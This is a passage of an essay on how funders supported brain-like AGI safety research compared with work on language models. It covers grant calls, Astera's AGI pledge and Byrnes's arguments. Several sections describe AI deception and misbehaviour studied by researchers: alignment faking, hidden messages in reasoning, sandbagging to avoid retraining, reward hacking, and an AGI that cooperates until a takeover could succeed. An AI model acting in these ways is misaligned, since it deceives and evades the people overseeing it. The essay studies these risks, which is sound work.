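But Larsen's odds are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the survey he gave about a 95% chance that deep learning would reach AGI (Lifland gave more than 80%). Added to his 30% for brain-like AGI, that makes about 125%, so the two possibilities must overlap by at least about 25 percentage points.

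That view is coherent, because Byrnes expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm "different from and more powerful than LLMs", but its programmers might still build it out of deep neural networks. On this reading, Larsen gave at most 5% to a brain-like AGI that did not use deep learning. Or he may have meant only that deep learning could eventually reach AGI, whether or not something else got there first, in which case the two numbers do not conflict.

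So 5% is a sensible low figure to try, and 50%, a cautious version of Byrnes's own view, can serve as the high one. The table shows how many of the 238 researchers would go to brain-like AGI under two assumptions about how quickly extra researchers become less useful.

| Odds of brain-like AGI | If returns fall quickly | If returns fall slowly | Actual number in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | Fewer than 1 | 4 |
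| 30% | 71 | 37 | 4 |
| 50% | 119 | 119 | 4 |

The first assumption is that the benefit of having *n* researchers on a scenario is *pt* log *n*, where *p* is the scenario's probability and *t* is its tractability, or how much progress a given amount of work produces. One more researcher then adds roughly *pt*/*n*. The best allocation makes this equal for both scenarios, since otherwise moving a researcher from one to the other would increase the total benefit. This means *n* is proportional to *pt*. If the two scenarios are equally tractable, this gives the funder's simple rule of allocating researchers in proportion to each scenario's probability.

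The second assumption replaces log *n* with the square root of *n*, so that the hundredth researcher is still fairly useful. The best allocation then concentrates people on the likelier scenario, with *n* proportional to the square of *pt*. At 30%, brain-like AGI gets about half as many people as under the first assumption. At 5%, even the four researchers of 2022 were too many. Nobody knows which curve describes alignment research better, so a funder who accepted the low odds could not tell from the headcount alone whether the agenda had too few people or too many.

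### What the odds leave out

These calculations assume that the two kinds of research are equally tractable, which may not be true. Researchers can often test an idea about language models on a real one within days, but nobody can run an experiment on a brain-like AGI. Under the first assumption, though, the difference in tractability would have to be large to justify the 2022 allocation, unless the probability is low. Research on brain-like AGI would have to be 25 times less productive at a probability of 30% and 58 times less at 50%, but only three times less at 5%.

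The calculation also assumes that everyone else's work would be useless if AGI turned out to be brain-like. Byrnes thinks most research on language models would be of little help, but the 2022 survey also covers other work. Larsen thought the approach of Aligned AI, a company with two to five researchers, might suit model-based reinforcement learning, the type of learning Byrnes expects. As Lifland understood it, the best-known method from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley would be useful mainly if deep learning fell short. Kosoy's proposals, which the survey lists under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also concern model-based agents. Team Shard was already using some of Byrnes's ideas.

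Adding everyone at these four groups would raise the count from four to about 44, or 18% of the total. This is far too high, because most people at the two larger institutes were doing other work. The true figure is between 1.7% and 18%, and the survey data don't allow a narrower estimate. An 18% share would be modestly too small if the odds are 30%, but more than enough if they are 5%.

Larsen expected the field to keep growing exponentially until AGI arrived, so that most safety research would happen shortly beforehand. If so, the small number of people in 2022 was no cause for alarm, since others could join once brain-like AGI looked closer. He made an exception for problems that need a long sequence of thought, which ten researchers could not solve in one year even if one researcher might solve them in ten. Byrnes's work on social instincts may be an example, since he needed about five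 years to reach a first sketch of an answer. A larger group might have got there sooner, but probably not in a few months.

There was also nobody to fill the missing places. Going from four people to 71 would have meant finding 67 who understood both alignment and neuroscience, or could quickly learn the one they lacked, as well as somebody to direct them. Byrnes did not want to supervise anyone. Many of the best candidates would have had to give up useful work elsewhere. A funder in 2022 had a much smaller choice to make, between paying for a fifth person on brain-like AGI and, say, a thirty-first on alignment at OpenAI. The fifth person would have had far more untouched problems to choose from, but much less help with them.

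## What larger grant programmes invited and funded

By 2025, several funders had enough money to pay for far more than one extra researcher. They published calls describing the AI safety research they wanted, and one funder asked specifically for neuroscience. Little of the neuroscience it wanted concerned brain-like AGI, because people who study the brain for AI safety have quite different aims.

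### Three reasons to study the brain

| Aim | Typical project | What it is meant to make safe |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for brain-like AGI | Work out the innate circuits behind compassion and turn them into a reward function | A future AGI that learns as a brain does |
| Improving current AI | Fine-tune a language model on recordings of brain activity | Language models and other existing systems |
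| Emulating a brain | Map an animal's neurons and simulate them, then eventually do the same for a person | The emulation itself |

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Its supporters hope that a copied human would keep human values without anyone having to understand them. In Byrnes's scenario, programmers could not rely on this, because they would have to write the reward function themselves.

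*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a long technical roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, covers all three aims. It argues that humans are the only known general intelligence and already do much of what safety researchers want from AI, such as coping with unfamiliar situations and cooperating. The roadmap assesses seven ways to learn from the brain. Three would mainly improve current systems: copying the brain's sensory representations to make AI harder to fool, fine-tuning models on brain data, and using neuroscience methods to interpret neural networks. Two others lead towards emulation: training "digital twins" that predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour, and building simulations from detailed biology.

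A sixth proposal is to design AI with an architecture closer to human cognition. The seventh, inferring the brain's loss functions, is the closest to Byrnes's agenda. A loss function measures how badly a learning system is doing, so this research would include finding out what the brain rewards. Even generous funding for the other six proposals could do very little for brain-like AGI safety.

### Coefficient Giving's call for technical research

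In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). The year before, it had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a report by Transformer, a news outlet that Open Philanthropy largely funded.

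Nearly all the areas concerned language models. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training and research on hidden messages in a model's written reasoning. Asked whether projects had to be about language models, it said they should either study such models or have insights "plausibly transferable to LLMs".

This condition would have been awkward for Byrnes, who sees hardly any overlap between the two safety problems. A machine-learning researcher who disagreed with him could have met it more easily, for example by proposing to test which kinds of reward function encourage AI systems to trick human raters into giving them high scores. The foundation wanted research on this behaviour, and the results might have been useful for both language models and brain-like AGI.

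The aintelope team's later work would have fitted this call even better. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether language models have stable goals and values across different inputs, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose were studying models that drift into pursuing one goal without limit. Byrnes had inspired the project, but it fitted the call better after it moved away from brain-like AGI.

The social-instinct programme could have fit under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", an area for entirely new research agendas. Applicants had to explain how they would avoid or reduce scheming, roughly an AI hiding its real aims until it can act on them. Byrnes has written a great deal about this danger. But moonshots were one of three areas for which the foundation had a high bar, and it encouraged anyone with a choice of topics to pick something else. It is also unclear how strictly the foundation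 would have applied the language-model condition to a moonshot, and a plan to record from a mouse's hypothalamus would have had little chance under a strict reading.

Asking for funding would have taken little effort, because the first step was a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy told people to have a low bar for sending one, partly because it wanted to measure demand. It also expected to fund some research outside the 21 areas.

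The foundation's summary of the areas did not mention brain-like AGI, but this omission does not show that the foundation rejected the topic. The foundation said its list was biased towards subjects its grant evaluators knew and was not meant to rank research by importance. It had not published the unsuccessful applications, so outsiders can't tell whether it turned down any proposals of this kind. The call also closed months before Byrnes added reward function design to his list.

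Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research at Northeastern University on how language models work internally. This was about 34 times the Long-Term Future Fund's grant to aintelope.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving tried a different approach with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on unsolved problems "that no one owns". Most of the problems on Byrnes's list fit that description, though someone other than Byrnes would have to be the founder.

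### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or under 7.5% of the applications. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000.

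This programme was more open than Open Philanthropy's. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad questions, one of which is how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions in the first place. The institute invited proposals on this question, which is close to Byrnes's own, even if they addressed none of its listed problems. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that projects on models that do not use text were eligible, as were teams of one or two. An independent researcher would usually be paired with an organisation that could manage the grant.

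One of the listed areas is cognitive science, applied to the people who supervise AI. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* covers questions such as whether to give more weight to confident raters, whether raters make better judgements after discussing a case, and how to keep auditors alert when nearly everything they check is harmless. A psychologist could do useful work on any of these without studying why people care about one another.

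Reinforcement learning offered the agenda a better opportunity. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for research on agents that exploit flaws in their rewards or deliberately underperform so that training will not change them. It suggests writing a policy that makes a simulated agent misbehave only after a certain number of steps. Such experiments would be relevant to Byrnes's worry about an AGI that hides what it is doing, though the agents would be much simpler.

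An applicant could have proposed testing the agenda's idea that a reward function may need to respond to an agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour. A researcher could train some small agents with rewards based only on behaviour and others with rewards that also respond to thoughts, then count how often each group learned to conceal a lie. UK AISI cites work by Baker and colleagues in which some ways of supervising how a model reaches its answers led to cheating that was increasingly hard to spot. A reward function that responds to an agent's thoughts might similarly teach the agent to disguise them.

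Larger parts of the agenda would have been harder to fit. UK AISI recommended projects of six to 24 months and said that applicants without evidence of relevant work were less likely to succeed. A project like Byrnes's five-year search for the circuits behind social instincts would have taken too long. He has also asked for a careful review of his neuroscience, which would have been a more realistic proposal, although applicants would have had to explain why it mattered for AI safety.

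They might have found an informed reader in Marcelo Mattar, one of the project's expert advisers. Mattar is a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and contributed to the NeuroAI roadmap.

Some of the awards fund highly theoretical work. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, an announcement by Stanford's management science and engineering department, describes two of them. Ben Van Roy will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. If the model is as general as he intends, it could apply to an AGI that learns like a brain. John Duchi, working with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, will study what data agents need to reflect honest human preferences.

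The three projects UK AISI chose to illustrate the range also differ from routine testing of language models. One is Scientist AI, LawZero's attempt to build a system with as little agency as possible. Another applies the economics of incentives to AI. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli hope to make the results of training more predictable. Ganguli is known for his work in theoretical neuroscience, but this project is about the mathematics of training and will include tests on transformers, the type of network used in language models.

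None of these five projects is about brain-like AGI or the origins of human motives, but they suggest that the reviewers were willing to support an unusual agenda if someone made a good case for it. Brooks (2026) reported for the research institute CIFAR, in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, that four more awards of up to $165,000 a year each went to Canadian projects.

UK AISI originally planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants.

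### Foresight's money for neurotechnology

Foresight Institute initially announced a much smaller programme of $1 million to $1.2 million a year for three subjects it considered underexplored: neurotechnology and brain emulation, security and cryptography, and situations involving several AI systems. An equal split would have given neurotechnology and brain emulation at most $400,000 a year.

Foresight hoped that faster progress on emulation could produce software with human values before an unaligned AGI existed. It was particularly interested in "lo-fi" emulation, which tries to reproduce how an animal thinks or behaves without copying all of its biology. One suggestion was to film a laboratory mouse throughout its life and train a model on the video, with no data from its brain. Such a model might predict the mouse's behaviour very well, but it would not necessarily reveal the innate rewards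 behind that behaviour, which Byrnes wants to understand in people.

The programme has since grown. Foresight Institute says in *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* that it awards a total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000, though the total probably covers its other subjects too. It has also said it is shifting the programme's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

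Of the three funders, Foresight came closest to asking for Byrnes's research. It invited proposals for simulated modules based on "specialized brain functions like empathy or social cognition". An applicant could have proposed to program the circuit Byrnes sketched in 2024 and test whether an agent with it learned to help others. The project would have been modest by the programme's standards and much closer to aintelope's original aim than the benchmarks were. The applicant would still have had to address Foresight's preference for ideas that could quickly become usable tools.

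Foresight's 2026 support for aintelope came from outside its neurotechnology programme. Most of the neuroscience projects that Foresight describes aim at emulation, better brain maps or connections between brains and computers. The table lists the awards from Foresight and the Alignment Project that are closest to the brain-like AGI safety agenda. Their published descriptions don't give individual amounts, so the last column gives each programme's usual range.

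| Award | Funder | Connection with Byrnes's agenda | Usual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Alignment Project | A general theory of how training goes wrong | £50,000 to £1 million |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Alignment Project | What an agent needs in order to learn what people want | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Self-other overlap | Foresight | An idea related to empathy, tested on current AI | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
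| X-ray mapping of the human brain | Foresight | Might reveal circuits for empathy and motivation | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| Canonical microcircuits | Foresight | AI based on wiring patterns that recur in the brain | $10,000 to over $300,000 |

The X-ray project could help Byrnes considerably. Its proposer wants to speed up very fine-resolution imaging enough to make human brain maps feasible, which Foresight Institute says might help researchers understand empathy, sociality and motivation, among other things. Byrnes is waiting for measurements of this sort from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Another grant gave seed money to a plan to measure how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs. The worm has only 302 neurons and no hypothalamus, so any benefit to his work would come much later.

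The microcircuit project might even make matters worse from his point of view. It aims to simulate human-like cognition with architectures modelled on the brain's repeated wiring patterns. If it succeeded, it could bring brain-like AGI closer without establishing what reward function to use, which is why he wants this kind of research to wait. A large budget for "brain-inspired safety" can therefore include grants he would prefer nobody made as well as ones he would welcome.

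### The self-other overlap experiment

Self-other overlap is harder to classify. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio started from the observation that people use some of the same neural activity to represent their own experiences and other people's. They proposed making an AI system represent itself and others more similarly, hoping this would make it less likely to deceive. Foresight Institute funded research on whether this works in reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

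The team reported its main results in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were nearly identical, except that one was about the model and the other was about someone else. They measured how much the model's internal activity differed between the two prompts, then fine-tuned the model to reduce that difference, without ever rewarding it for telling the truth.

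To test the result, they told the model that a burglar called Bob wanted to steal an expensive object and did not know which of two rooms it was in. Bob asked which room to go to. The researchers counted the answer as deceptive if the model sent him to the room with the cheap object.

| Language model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
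| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The change had little effect on the models' general abilities. The team trained small reinforcement-learning agents in a simulated game and found less deception there too.

The effects are large, but the training prompts also involved Bob and a choice between rooms, so the main test is weak evidence about lies in other settings. The scenario is also odd because many people would think it right to mislead a burglar. Training a model to tell him where the valuables are makes it more honest, but not kinder to its owner.

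Byrnes's theory of compassion also relies on an overlap, as in the example of Ahmed's good news, but the overlap is brief and you can still tell Ahmed from yourself. An agent that confused the two might eat when Ahmed is hungry rather than feed him.

AE Studio's method changes the representations directly and needs no reward function. It starts from a finished model in which researchers can compare activity on matching prompts. In a brain-like AGI that kept learning, they would have to find the relevant concepts among millions of unlabelled ones, and the system might later relearn the distinction because it was useful. The experiment is best understood as an attempt to improve current AI with an idea from neuroscience. It uses no brain data and does not show how to write the reward function that Byrnes is looking for.

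### Why funders concentrated on existing models

Open Philanthropy's reasoning was that AI systems might automate most knowledge work within a few years and would probably be language-model agents much like the existing ones. It also argued that researchers could learn to recognise misalignment by producing and studying it in the laboratory before it caused a disaster. Such experiments can often yield results within months, which makes the grants easier to judge.

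Short timelines do not always lead to this conclusion. When Foresight announced its programme, it cited the possibility of short timelines as a reason to support neglected subjects. The disagreement is partly about what happens if the popular approaches fail. If AGI arrives soon and is a language model, money spent studying the hypothalamus will have contributed almost nothing. If language models stall first, there may be more time than expected, but the experience gained from studying them could be much less useful.

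OpenAI made a related argument when it gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. It wanted outside researchers to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" because nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will last. Brain-like AGI safety is largely uncorrelated with OpenAI's own research. Open Philanthropy accepted part of this reasoning, saying that current approaches might all be insufficient for superintelligence. It opened the moonshots area in response, but kept most of its attention on problems that researchers could study immediately.

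Funders also seem to care more about the subject of an experiment than the question behind it. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects in a later round. Most were about misuse or the evaluation of AI agents, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But one, at the University of Toronto, examines how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents. How groups enforce norms is close to Byrnes's interests, and here it was funded as a study of language models.

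Funders also need somebody to receive a large grant. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies the weaknesses of advanced AI systems, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving and others. That is at least twenty times what Byrnes thinks all technical alignment research outside language models receives annually. FAR.AI already had staff, managers and a record of published experiments, and it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A foundation that wanted to spend a tenth as much on brain-like AGI safety would first have had to find someone willing to build an organisation.

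Another obstacle, suggested by Open Philanthropy's admission about its evaluators, is that foundations tend to list subjects their staff can judge, and few of their staff know much about the hypothalamus. Researchers who read those lists then have little reason to learn about it, so the next evaluators are unlikely to know more. A foundation could break this cycle cheaply by hiring a neuroscientist to review a few proposals, and it would not need to decide first whether Byrnes is right.

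## Astera's billion-dollar programme to build brain-inspired AGI

Astera, the foundation that employs Byrnes, wants its neuroscientists and AI researchers to build AGI based on the brain's principles. With both kinds of researcher on staff, it can easily find people to judge a proposal about the brain.

Jed McCaleb founded Astera in 2020 with his wife, the biologist Seemay Chou. Its AGI team, long known as Obelisk, was small until the winter of 2025–26, when Astera announced two large funding pledges. In December, Astera (2025) launched a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for working out how the primate brain recognises faces, and pledged more than $600 million to it over ten years. In February, McCaleb (2026) named Dileep George as the new head of AGI research and committed over $1 billion to that research over the coming decade. The two pledges are separate, according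 to *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a Forbes article that QOSHE republished. Forbes estimated McCaleb's fortune at $3.9 billion, so the two pledges together amount to about two-fifths of it.

George has worked across neuroscience and AI for two decades. As a doctoral student he co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins, and he later co-founded Vicarious, whose software learned to solve CAPTCHAs (the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots) from few examples. He came to Astera from Google DeepMind with a colleague, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla.

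George told Forbes that he hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. Astera cannot match the pay at OpenAI, but he thinks a philanthropist suits this stage of the work better than investors do, because a start-up has to worry about its next demo and funding round. The neuroscience side was also recruiting that summer. One advertisement, Astera's *Research Scientist, All-Optical Working Memory*, was for someone to read and alter what mice hold in working memory.

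Astera says in *Neuro-AI* that its AI team measures progress on tasks that people still do much better than the best AI. The description includes no scores or other results, but a laboratory that hired its leaders within the past year would not normally have many.

### What Astera means by "brain-inspired"

McCaleb and George bonded at their first meeting over their doubt that bigger transformers would lead to AGI. In the February announcement, McCaleb argued that current systems could not pursue a goal through a long series of actions or keep learning from experience as people do. He thinks the brain uses principles that engineers have missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Forbes that he expected AGI to need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than a single sweeping one.

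Astera plans to use principles of how the brain works rather than copy a brain neuron by neuron. Its neuroscientists look for these principles, its engineers try them out in software, and problems with the software suggest new experiments.

Tsao's team hypothesizes that the brain represents the world by combining basic units according to rules, much as a language combines words. The researchers plan to record from large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, and to infer a possible code from the recordings. They will then use the code to write activity into the brain and check whether it has the predicted effect. They intend to start with mice running mazes, and hope one day to write directions into a brain for a maze the animal has never seen. Success would be much stronger evidence for the code than a correlation between neural activity and behaviour.

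The neuroscientists ultimately aim to understand consciousness and learn to engineer it, according to Astera's *Neuro*. George's team does not need them to succeed at that, because a good account of how the brain tracks objects, or separates what a thing is from where it is, would be useful to an engineer even if it did not explain consciousness.

On the AI side, Lázaro-Gredilla leads research on world-models with "hierarchical latent variables". A latent variable is something a model infers rather than observes directly. "Making dinner" could be one, with "chopping onions" below it and individual hand movements below that. A planner with this hierarchy can choose between making dinner and going for a walk without planning each hand movement.

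George's earlier research shows more exactly what he takes from the brain. In 2021 he and his colleagues described clone-structured cognitive graphs, which learn a map from a sequence of observations and actions. In a hotel where every floor has an identical corridor, a robot running a simple program would treat all the corridors as one place and get lost. George's program has several copies, or clones, of the state "corridor", and learns to use a different one for each floor because different things happen before and after it. The robot can then find a route by searching the resulting graph of places and the actions that connect them.

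*eMEM* (2026), a paper on memory for robots, explains that the same mechanism reproduces the behaviour of some real neurons. These include place cells, which fire at a particular location, and splitter cells, which fire differently at the same location depending on the animal's route. George and Lázaro-Gredilla later helped extend the idea into a theory of the hippocampus. Astera may use a quite different design, but the hotel example illustrates the general approach. The robot learns where everything is and how to get there, but its map does not determine whether it goes to its own room or breaks into somebody else's.

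### How closely this matches the system Byrnes worries about

In an open reply to George, written while George was still at DeepMind, Byrnes said that they strongly agreed about how future AGI would work. Both expected it to come from something other than language models, though Byrnes said he was less confident of this than George. Both also thought the key might be a "common cortical algorithm", a single learning method that the whole cortex uses, with local adjustments, for everything from vision to language. George often distinguishes the "new brain" from the "old brain", which Byrnes considers not too different from his own division into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem.

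Astera's published research questions cover most of the model-based learner that Byrnes describes.

| Part of the learner | Related research at Astera |
|---|---|
| World-model | Hierarchical models; how the brain represents objects; the structure of the neocortex |
| Planning | How higher-level planning arises; what an agent needs to reason about things that did not happen |
| Learning which plans are good | How an agent connects rare rewards with the actions that earned them |
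| Learning throughout life | How an agent adapts to a changing environment |
| Reward function | No project on the AI side; the neuroscientists ask how the self "acquires motivations" |
| Social instincts | None listed |

The brain areas that Astera names or has hired people to study, such as the visual system and the rest of the neocortex, are in the Learning Subsystem. Tsao's group is also building an atlas of what each brain region represents and how the regions connect. The atlas could eventually include the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes thinks human drives originate, but Astera presents it as a guide to the brain's model of the world.

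The research on rare rewards is no exception, because it takes the rewards as given. Suppose a household robot earns a reward at the end of each day if a camera shows a clean kitchen. Better methods would help the robot work out which of its thousands of actions had earned the reward. They would also help it learn more quickly to hide dirty plates in a cupboard, since that would earn the same reward. Byrnes wants somebody to work out what the robot should be rewarded for.

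The neuroscientists' question about motivation is closer to Byrnes's. It is one clause in a long description of research on perception, thought and the self, and Astera has not explained how the team would study it. McCaleb told Forbes that the things still missing from transformers include motivation, planning and decision-making, but he was talking about what AI needs to become more capable. Byrnes agrees that AGI will need motives, so he wants people to find good ones before anyone supplies the rest of what it needs.

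The balance of the research has not moved in his direction. Astera's *AGI Program*, an earlier description of the Obelisk team, listed three research questions. The current list has six, and the additions are about advanced reasoning, world-models and the neocortex.

### Byrnes's disagreement with George

Byrnes wrote his reply after hearing George on The Trajectory podcast, in the episode *Dileep George - Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*. He called George brilliant and well-intentioned, and described his own life's work as preparing for the possibility that people like George would succeed.

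He objected to the order of the research, because he wanted people to learn how to give an AGI docile or kind motives before learning exactly how it should store and update its knowledge. He could not remember George ever discussing an AGI's motives, so he went through several answers that George or others might give.

One possible answer is to build an AGI without motives. Hawkins, George's former partner at Numenta, has compared intelligence to a map, which can show the way to a goal but has no goals of its own. The robot's graph of the hotel fits that description. But Byrnes pointed out that people will want AGI to design factories and invent new fields of science. Such work takes planning and much trial and error, and he thinks an agent will do it only if it wants to, so somebody will eventually build an AGI with motives.

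Others believe that an AI will be dangerous only if its makers deliberately give it dangerous drives, such as a wish to dominate. Byrnes replied with the example of a merely curious AI. If it realised that people might one day leave it with nothing interesting to do, it would have a reason to gain control over its situation to prevent this.

A more modest answer is that the right motives may become obvious once researchers understand the learning algorithm. Byrnes did not think this was crazy, but he believed researchers already knew enough about the algorithm to start work on motives. He thought that learning more about the cortex would "basically not help", but that reverse-engineering parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help.

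George argued in the interview that AI would develop gradually, so people would notice problems and adapt. Byrnes answered that people planning a coup usually wait until they expect to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and trying slightly harder each time. An AGI with bad motives might likewise cooperate for as long as it suited it, leaving its developers few problems to notice.

Byrnes ended by inviting George to work on motives with him. Both men now depend on the same founder's money, and Byrnes still objects to Astera's attempt to build AGI.

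### Astera's safety case

Astera acknowledges in *Neuro & AGI* a "real risk" that AI could destroy what humans care about. It also expects that people will have to change over the next few decades to remain relevant, and it wants to help them do so. It gives three reasons for building brain-inspired systems anyway: the research may uncover safer routes to advanced AI, open publication is better than secrecy, and people will find brain-like systems easier to understand and control.

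According to Astera's *AI Safety*, finding out that a brain-like approach is much more or less risky than the alternatives could push AI research worldwide in a safer direction. This could happen if George's team produces early versions of a brain-like AGI, because researchers could then give the same agent different reward functions and compare how it treated other agents. This would teach them much more than aintelope's tests, which used standard algorithms.

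But the experiments would have to study rewards, and Astera has not listed any that do. A team could find out exactly how an agent learns and plans without knowing whether it is safe, because that depends on what the agent is trying to get. If the experiments showed that the agent was unsafe, the laboratory would have discovered how to build a dangerous agent and would have to persuade everyone else not to use the discovery.

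McCaleb wrote that progress on AGI is "better served by distributed work across the field" than by keeping insights secret. Tsao's group intends to release its results, data and code as they come. In *AI Safety*, however, Astera promises to weigh the implications before it releases code or publishes results. These commitments may conflict, and *AI Safety* does not specify who would decide or what sort of finding Astera would withhold.

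Openness would let outside researchers design a reward function for George's actual algorithm rather than for a rough guess at it. Astera may also find it easier to stay open than OpenAI did. Forbes attributes OpenAI's turn to secrecy to competition and a huge need for capital, and Astera already has its money. But a company that wanted a quick profit could give the published algorithm a reward for making money, and Astera could not take the algorithm back. Byrnes guesses that a human-level AGI of this type might run on a single gaming graphics card. If he is right, hobbyists could use it too. Publishing a reward function that reliably produced kindness would carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to do the research in the order Byrnes prefers.

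McCaleb told Forbes that if AI works more like the human brain, "there's a better chance we can understand it". He said today's systems are abstract and may end up very alien. George hopes new designs will be more transparent and controllable as well as more efficient.

This argument has some merit. A person could inspect the graph of a small hotel and see which route the robot was about to take. Tsao's research might also help with Byrnes's plans, because his proposed social rewards require programmers to find an AGI's concepts of joy or anger among millions of unlabelled ones. If the brain combines basic units by fixed rules, and an AGI did the same, programmers would have a better idea of where to look. So Byrnes probably goes too far when he says that research on the cortex will hardly help at all, since it could make a good reward function easier to build once somebody had thought of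 one.

They would still have to decide what to reward, though. The word "aligned" obscures this gap in both announcements. Astera hopes for systems "naturally aligned with human cognition", and McCaleb for systems aligned with how people think and perceive. But an AI could share all of our concepts without caring about anything we care about, just as a successful con artist understands a victim's hopes and fears without sharing them.

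Even a more controllable design would help only if its owners chose to keep controlling it. George said in the interview with The Trajectory that he wanted strong AI to remain a tool. Byrnes responded by asking whether AGIs would eventually found and run almost all companies. An owner might prefer to stay in charge and ask an AGI for advice, but a rival could become far richer by letting AGIs start 100,000 businesses at once. Laws against this would be easy to evade, since a human could sign the paperwork while an AGI made the decisions.

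Astera funds some safety research besides Byrnes's. The largest such effort is Simplex, a group that studies how artificial and biological networks organise information internally. Simplex has developed a way to describe these structures geometrically and is now applying it to the most advanced AI systems. The aim is to give people better tools for monitoring and steering AI. Such tools might reveal that an agent was hiding a plan, but choosing a reward function that wouldn't motivate it to hide one is a separate problem.

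### Comparing the money

Spread evenly, Astera's commitment to AGI research comes to $100 million a year, with another $60 million for neuroscience. Actual spending in 2026 was probably lower. If George reached his goal of 30 researchers, $100 million would be $3.3 million per researcher, which is a lot even with a generous computing budget. According to a job-board summary of Astera's *Chief Operations Officer (COO)* advertisement, a research programme combining neuroscience, AI and bioengineering had a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. It is unclear whether this covers one pledge or parts of both.

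Nobody has published a comparable figure for safety, and Astera gives no budget for Simplex, so any ratio depends on an assumption. If one researcher on brain-like AGI safety costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the five full-time researchers in Arb Research's highest estimate for 2025 would cost $1.5 million. Astera's AGI programme would then have 67 times as much money a year as the whole safety agenda, or 333 times as much if Byrnes were the only researcher.

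These ratios are illustrative. They leave out Simplex and anything George's team might do for safety as part of its main work. They also leave out the neuroscience pledge and every other organisation building systems of this kind. Even if the safety researchers cost three times as much as assumed, the gap would be more than twentyfold.

One per cent of $100 million would narrow the gap by paying for three more researchers at the assumed cost, which would increase the agenda's staff by at least 60%. Unlike most funders, Astera also already has people who understand both reinforcement learning and the brain. It could ask a few of them to study reward functions without hiring anyone.

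### Other money outside language models

In 2024, Semafor reported in *Bill Gates backs an AI wildcard* that the Gates Foundation had given Numenta $2.7 million to develop open software based on Hawkins's theory of the brain. Two companies have since raised far more for research on approaches other than scaling language models.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised $1 billion in the first funding round for his new laboratory, AMI, according to Forbes. AMI builds world-models, which Quanta Magazine has compared to a snow globe that an AI carries inside itself and uses to try out decisions. According to *K-PWM* (2026), a paper on world-models for robots, LeCun wants an AI to predict the results of its possible actions, evaluate them and plan towards its objectives.

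This is close to half of Byrnes's learner. AMI is not trying to reverse-engineer the brain, but Byrnes's definition of brain-like AGI does not require that. LeCun's system would qualify if it could do everything people can do, for the same underlying reasons. It would differ from brain-like AGI if, for instance, it learned a good model of the world but did not develop new desires from experience as people do. Either way, someone would have to choose its objectives, and Byrnes rejects LeCun's proposal for doing so.

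Flourish has a narrower aim. The company studies real neurons in the hope of running AI on about as much power as a laptop uses, instead of a rack of servers. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion by June 2026, from investors including Jeff Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm. Flourish could copy the brain's efficiency without copying its way of learning or its drives, and the result might be an ordinary language model that uses much less electricity. But the same savings would apply to a brain-like AGI, and would let many more people afford to run one.

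## What follows if brain-like AGI arrives with few people prepared

Far more money now goes into building brain-like systems than into making them safe. Byrnes explains why this alarms him in two posts, *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and *Foom & Doom 2*. "Foom" is an old nickname for a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. "Doom" is the human extinction he expects to follow unless somebody has solved the alignment problem. He guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance instead expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

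His case that the world is unprepared has four parts:

1. Language models will not become AGI, and a different learning method will.
2. Once somebody finds that method, a small team with modest computing power can use it.
3. The method will go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence within about two years, and perhaps much faster.
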